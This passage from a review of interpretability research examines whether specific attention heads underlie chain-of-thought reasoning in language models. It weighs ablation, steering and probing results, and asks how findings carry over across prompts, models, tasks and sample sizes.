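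*Cognitive Mirrors* also masked the calculation heads while Llama-3.1-8B solved 100 GSM8K problems, and correct answers fell from 82 to 38. Bair and colleagues reached almost the same accuracy by removing five heads. If *Cognitive Mirrors* masked all 59 calculation heads, most of them may have contributed little to the drop. The paper reports no random baseline for this test.

### Steering towards correct reasoning

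If the selected heads help a model reason, strengthening the right signal in them might improve its answers. *Cognitive Mirrors* averaged each head's output over correct answers and over incorrect ones, then shifted the output along the difference between the two averages. On a test of finding answers in a passage, this raised the number of correct answers by 2 to 9 out of 49 in the four models tested. On the 100 GSM8K problems, the gains were 0 to 2, which could easily be due to chance.

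Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) test steering more thoroughly in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters on a puzzle they call ChainSearch, in which the model must combine some of six given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, it might first try 6 × 75 = 450. It can't reach the target from there, so it writes a token that restores the original numbers, and then finds that 10 × 50 − 75 = 425. A program can check every position in the search, so the experimenters know at each step whether the target can still be reached. The trained model solved 71 per cent of its test problems.

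A probe could predict whether the final answer would be right, and it became more reliable as the solution progressed. By the end it scored about 0.94, meaning it would rank a random correct solution above a random incorrect one about 94 per cent of the time. Nwadike and colleagues then added vectors to the outputs of attention heads and other components as the model wrote. They obtained these vectors from the probe, from the average difference between correct and incorrect solutions, and by directly optimising a vector to make correct answers more probable.

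None of the three consistently helped. Among the tests on attention heads with 256 problems, the two best results each corrected 5 wrong answers, but one also made 4 right answers wrong and the other made 3 wrong. Steering 22 heads at once with probe vectors corrected 3 answers and made 7 wrong. Choosing the heads whose outputs differed most between correct and incorrect solutions worked no better than choosing heads at random. Intervening at more points in the solution changed more answers, but mostly for the worse.

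These results are good evidence that a model does not necessarily use a signal that a probe can read. Its activations may encode that a search is going well without that information affecting its next step. This weakens any argument that relies on probing alone, including the inference from classifier scores to functional roles in *Cognitive Mirrors*.

The steering results don't rule out that a small set of heads carries the reasoning in ChainSearch. Nwadike and colleagues did not remove any heads, so the heads they steered might still be necessary. Adding a fixed vector is also a poor way to improve some kinds of head. A head that retrieves the next number should produce different outputs for a 10 and a 75, and adding the same vector in both cases would not help it produce the right one. The model is also tiny and was trained on only one puzzle, so larger models might respond differently.

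The steering results do not contradict the small GSM8K gains in *Cognitive Mirrors* either. Out of 256 answers, steering corrected 5 and made 3 wrong, so a 95 per cent interval for the true effect runs from a loss of about 1.4 percentage points to a gain of about 2.9. Both experiments are consistent with no improvement or with a real improvement of one or two points.

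## Whether the findings carry over to other prompts, models and tasks

Most of the experiments so far tested a few models on one kind of problem with one prompt format. Their results could hold elsewhere in three senses. The same heads might do the same job, for example if L16H21 fetches the first number of a sum however the question is worded. Different heads might use the same mechanism at a similar depth, for example if two models both fetch numbers about halfway through their layers. Or only the sparsity might carry over, so that each setting depends mostly on a few heads but those heads do different things.

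Only the mechanism and the sparsity can carry over between separately trained models, because a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the weights of heads 3 and 21 in one layer of a standard transformer would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Training is therefore no more likely to put a particular job in head 21 than in any other head in that layer. Head numbers can carry over when one model starts from another's weights, as in fine-tuning. Experimenters found the same heads, L16H21 and L15H13, in both Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the newer model inherited them.

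*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond: what they do, when they appear in training, where they are in the network, how they connect to other components, and which region of the space of possible weights they occupy. Trott tested timing and location for a very simple type of head, which attends to the previous token, in four sizes of Pythia model. Each size had nine versions, trained on the same data from different random starting values. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but their location varied more. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some versions and layer 4 in others. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether the models depend on them. Still, if such a simple head forms in different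 layers of near-identical models, "a similar depth" can only be approximate for more complicated heads.

### Instructions and worked examples

A few-shot prompt and the phrase "Let's think step by step" can lead a model to write much the same steps, but the model may not use the same heads for both. Dutta and colleagues, Dura and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues all gave their models worked examples, so their findings may not carry over to the phrase alone. The closest evidence on whether the heads are shared comes from simpler tasks with short answers and no written steps.

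Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, compared prompting by example with prompting by instruction on about 50 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They averaged each head's output over prompts that the model answered correctly, then inserted that average into an uninformative prompt, with either shuffled answers in its examples or irrelevant text in place of an instruction. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they scored each head by the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. If the insertion raises the probability of "Cairo" from 5 to 12 per cent, the head scores 0.07 on that prompt. They took the 20 highest-scoring heads for each kind of prompt. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after the models were trained to follow instructions.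 That is more than chance would produce, since random sets would share fewer than one, but most of the top heads were specific to one kind of prompt. The top heads for examples also scored much higher than those for instructions, which suggests that the models spread the processing of instructions over more heads. An experimenter who used examples could therefore find a sparser set of heads than one who used instructions.

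*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much more overlap by looking for heads whose decoded output describes the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the output of L16H25 decodes to words such as "cities" both when the prompt is a request for Japan's capital and when it gives pairs such as "England: London". A head qualified if one of its top ten decoded words described the task in at least a tenth of the prompts. Over 17 tasks, the two kinds of prompt shared an average of 73 per cent of these heads, counting only prompts that led to correct answers. Activating the heads in a prompt with no task description recovered between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task.

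These results are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect and Yang and colleagues selected them by their content. A head's output can identify the task under both prompts but influence the answer much more under one. Yang and colleagues found that the heads they selected were more active when the model answered correctly, and that strengthening the heads' outputs repaired some failed prompts. If the same is true of CoT, a new prompt could change how much removing a head harms performance without changing the head's role.

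Worked examples matter less to newer models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested instruction-tuned models on GSM8K and MATH, always asking them to reason step by step. Standard scoring programs took the last number in the output as the answer, which penalised models that put their answer in a box and then kept writing. After the team corrected this, models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B rarely did better with eight worked examples than with none. In most settings, replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" did little harm. Examples helped some weaker or older models considerably, including Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2 7B. The heads that copied answers from solved examples in Dutta and colleagues' tests of Llama-2 7B may therefore matter less in newer models.

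### Rewordings of the same task

Changes in wording can alter a circuit even when the kind of prompt stays the same. Wu and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small handles subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet". The circuits for individual prompts fell into two groups according to the template, with almost no overlap between the groups. However, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports an agreement circuit that withstood most changes to the sentence, though not the addition of an adverb before the verb. With the other changes, it scored 81 to 88 per cent on a sufficiency test, compared with 83 per cent on the original template.

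Overlap between two circuits poorly predicts whether one will work in place of the other. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested 136 pairs of variants of the same task. In 86 pairs, the circuit found on one variant worked on the other but not vice versa, so at most 50 pairs worked in both directions. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions and 0.55 for pairs that worked in only one.

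One-way transfer makes sense if harder variants need everything that easier ones need, plus something more. Similarly, in the agreement circuit, activations from other templates worked in the simplest template, but activations from the simplest template did not work well in the others. If CoT behaves the same way, heads found on short chains with a fixed layout may still matter in longer chains, but will not be enough to produce them.

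Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits found with words of one frequency scored 0.81 to 0.99 when tested on words of another. To check that this measure could detect a real difference, the experimenters trained models either to copy a token from the prompt or to recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. Transfer scores stayed high within each method but fell between them. Little overlap between the heads used on two CoT prompts would therefore not prove that the model reasons differently on them. An experimenter would also have to test each set of heads on the other prompt.

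Nguyen and colleagues found that the main decision heads were stable across three formats, but all three presented the same parts of each inference in the same order. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) suggests that order can matter. In a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, circuits clustered by prompt format, including the order of the two names, although many of the signals between components recurred across formats.

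### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Showing that heads serve CoT specifically requires a comparison with direct answers, but models often reason in writing even when the prompt asks them not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 open-weight models with up to 35 billion parameters. When they told the models not to show any working "under any circumstances", a third of the answers were still long, meaning over 16 tokens. With their standard request for the final answer only, the share of long answers on GSM8K averaged 43 per cent and ranged from 0 to 100 per cent between models.

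In a sample of long answers on GSM8K, 63 per cent included a step towards the solution, and most of the others only added text, such as a restatement of the question. Roughly a quarter of the supposedly direct answers on GSM8K therefore contained reasoning. These steps helped the models. On MATH problems that drew a long answer, they got 38.0 per cent right, compared with 17.7 per cent when they had to answer at once and 46.9 per cent with CoT.

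To force an immediate answer, Ariel and colleagues wrote the start of the answer box themselves and stopped the model after 16 more tokens. If long answers are as accurate as CoT and short ones are as accurate as forced answers, the apparent gain from CoT over a requested direct answer should be

$$\text{apparent gain} = (1 - w)(C - F)$$

where $w$ is the share of long answers, $C$ is accuracy with CoT and $F$ is accuracy with forced answers. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model tested with its reasoning mode switched off, still gave long answers to 79 per cent of the MATH problems. CoT improved its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers, so the formula predicts an apparent gain of 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7.

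The same problem can make heads that serve only written reasoning look general. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent with CoT and 20 per cent when forced to answer at once. When asked to answer directly, it still writes out its reasoning half the time, so it scores 50 per cent. If we remove heads that matter only for written steps, all three scores become 20 per cent. Accuracy falls by 60 points with CoT and by 30 points when the model is asked to answer directly, so the heads seem to matter for both, although they contribute nothing when the model answers at once.

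Some of the head experiments avoid this. Shan and colleagues supplied the word "Total:" before the count, and Dura and colleagues patched heads at the position just before the answer. Showing the model examples that contain only answers may also help. Five such examples reduced the share of long answers on GSM8K from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent. But examples may engage different heads, as Davidson and colleagues found, and Ariel and colleagues warn that forcing an answer can change how some models respond. Experiments that attribute a difference to written steps should therefore test more than one way of getting direct answers and report how many answers were long.

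### The same task in different models

*A Implies B* gives the clearest comparison of a logic circuit across models. A typical problem states that A or B implies C, that D implies E, and that A is true, B is false and D is true. The model has to find the value of C, and should begin its proof with "A is true". Patching experiments found four groups of heads in each of Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. The table describes the main example of each group in Gemma-2-9B.

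| Group | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | L19H11 | From the letter in the question, attends to the rule that ends with that letter |
| Rule-moving | L23H6 | Carries information about the rule to the position where the answer begins |
| Fact-processing | L26H12 | Attends to the relevant fact |
| Decision | L30H9 | Attends to the letter that should come first in the proof |

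This is good evidence that a mechanism can recur in different heads. It also broadly agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding in other models that heads that match rule conditions come before heads that choose a premise. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the rule-locating and decision heads worked again when the model needed a rule later in its proof, so the same heads can serve more than one written step.

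Unlike the smaller models, Gemma-2-27B had extra heads that attended to the words "and" and "or", and some of its fact-processing heads influenced the answer directly instead of going through the decision heads. The extra heads may be due more to the task than to the model's size, because the experimenters tested Gemma-2-27B on problems with both words but tested the smaller models only on "or".

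Three-layer transformers trained only on these problems reached nearly perfect accuracy but worked differently from the pretrained models. Their layers mixed the processing of facts with the writing of the proof, and their second layer already contained a partial answer. The pretrained models did most of this work only after reading the question. This difference is a reason for caution about Cabannes and colleagues' suggestion that large models have circuits like those in small models trained from scratch.

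Within a single model, the heads that perform a task can change during training while the mechanism stays the same. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head L4H6 began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion. L5H9 lost the ability to continue sequences such as days of the week towards the end of training, as L11H0 became better at it. Yet the main steps of the name-completion circuit stayed stable and were similar in the larger models.

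On all four tasks that Tigges and colleagues studied, larger models tended to have circuits with more components, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9. Five heads in a small model may therefore correspond to many more in a large one. All the models came from one family with the same training data, and the tasks were simple enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible solutions, might show less agreement.

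Results can also be less consistent between model families. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) applied one search procedure to twelve combinations of task and model across two families. The procedure gave a meaningful result each time, but the type of head that mattered most was different in every combination. It differed even on the name task, which all three models with about a billion parameters solved almost perfectly. Results can differ even between models with the same kind of training. Among Park and colleagues' distilled models, removing emergent heads reduced the number of problems solved by the smaller model but not the larger one.

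### Narrow tests and wider behaviour

A head found on one task may have other functions that don't show up on that task. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built a tool for examining heads on a broad sample of text and used it on Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had previously described one head as measuring the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. In the broader sample, the head also connected the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". Its activations for the three functions formed separate clusters.

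Another head had seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also worked in dialogues and in tasks that involved judging a text's tone, where it appeared to find whatever item the model was about to repeat. Luger and colleagues think the head may have one broad function rather than several, but they haven't yet described it precisely enough to test.

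Near-perfect results on a controlled test can also give an incomplete picture of what a head does. A third head seemed to attend from a place to something that didn't belong with it. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities and claimed they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. But in ordinary text, many of the head's strongest activations did not clearly fit this pattern, and some had nothing to do with places.

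The same could be true of L16H21 and L15H13, which experimenters know mainly from direct arithmetic and GSM8K.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how specific circuits are to their tasks. They found circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then compared the damage to each task from removing its own circuit with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. For example, if removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points and removing the others lowers it by an average of 55, the difference is 5 points. Across tasks and models, the difference averaged only 0.7 points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Yet removing a circuit usually did more damage than removing random components.

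These figures reflect MLP blocks more than heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks. Of the three shared heads, one mostly attended to the start of the text and two attended to relevant words whatever the task. The lack of specificity did not extend to addition. Removing components in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit cut accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks. Arithmetic may therefore be unusually easy to localise, which would make GSM8K a poor guide to reasoning in general.

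Li and Subramani found that the choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task did. They measured overlap as the number of components two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Two methods applied to the same task gave an average overlap of 0.23, while one method applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. Researchers who use different methods could therefore disagree about whether a result carries over even if the models work in the same way.

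### More problems or more models

Testing more problems gives a more precise estimate for the model under test, but says nothing about how much models differ. Suppose an experimenter wants to estimate the average damage from removing five heads across a population of models, using $M$ models and $N$ problems each. If the true damage varies between models with standard deviation $\tau$, and the damage on individual problems varies within a model with standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the estimate is

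$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2}{MN}}$$

Testing on more problems reduces only the second term. The GSM8K losses in Bair and colleagues' six models have a standard deviation of about 14 points, which we can use as a rough value for $\tau$. A plausible value for $\sigma$ is 50 points, because each answer is either right or wrong.

| Models | Problems per model | Total answers | Standard error (points) |
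|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 14.9 |
| 1 | 1,319 | 1,319 | 14.1 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 6.1 |

Testing six models on 100 problems each more than halves the error, whereas running the whole GSM8K test set on one model barely reduces it and requires more than twice as many answers. This calculation assumes the models are independent samples. Bair and colleagues' models come from only two families, and models in a family often share training data and design, so six of them provide less information than six unrelated models would. Trott also points out that researchers rarely define the population they want to describe, and that the models available to them are not a representative sample of possible models.

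Looking at heads in many models has become easier. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. Researchers can use these pages to help choose which heads to test.

The most closely studied models are small by current standards. In their tests of CoT, Bair and colleagues, Bogdan and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues removed heads only from models with up to about 15 billion parameters. Most of the reasoning models in these experiments learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so they may not use the same heads as DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues did study DeepSeek-R1, but only with probes.

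The tasks are also narrow, mostly arithmetic, competition mathematics, short deductions and counting. They don't include long programming jobs, or work that requires searching for information or using other software, where a model may have to retrieve something it wrote many thousands of tokens earlier. Luger and colleagues note that heads that attend over long distances have been studied less than other heads.

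Frontier reasoning models remain the largest gap in the evidence. Outside researchers can't remove heads from a commercial model without access to its weights, although developers can examine their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Haiku 3.5. Ariel and colleagues report that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Even the developers would have to force these models to answer directly before comparing the heads used for direct answers with those used for CoT.
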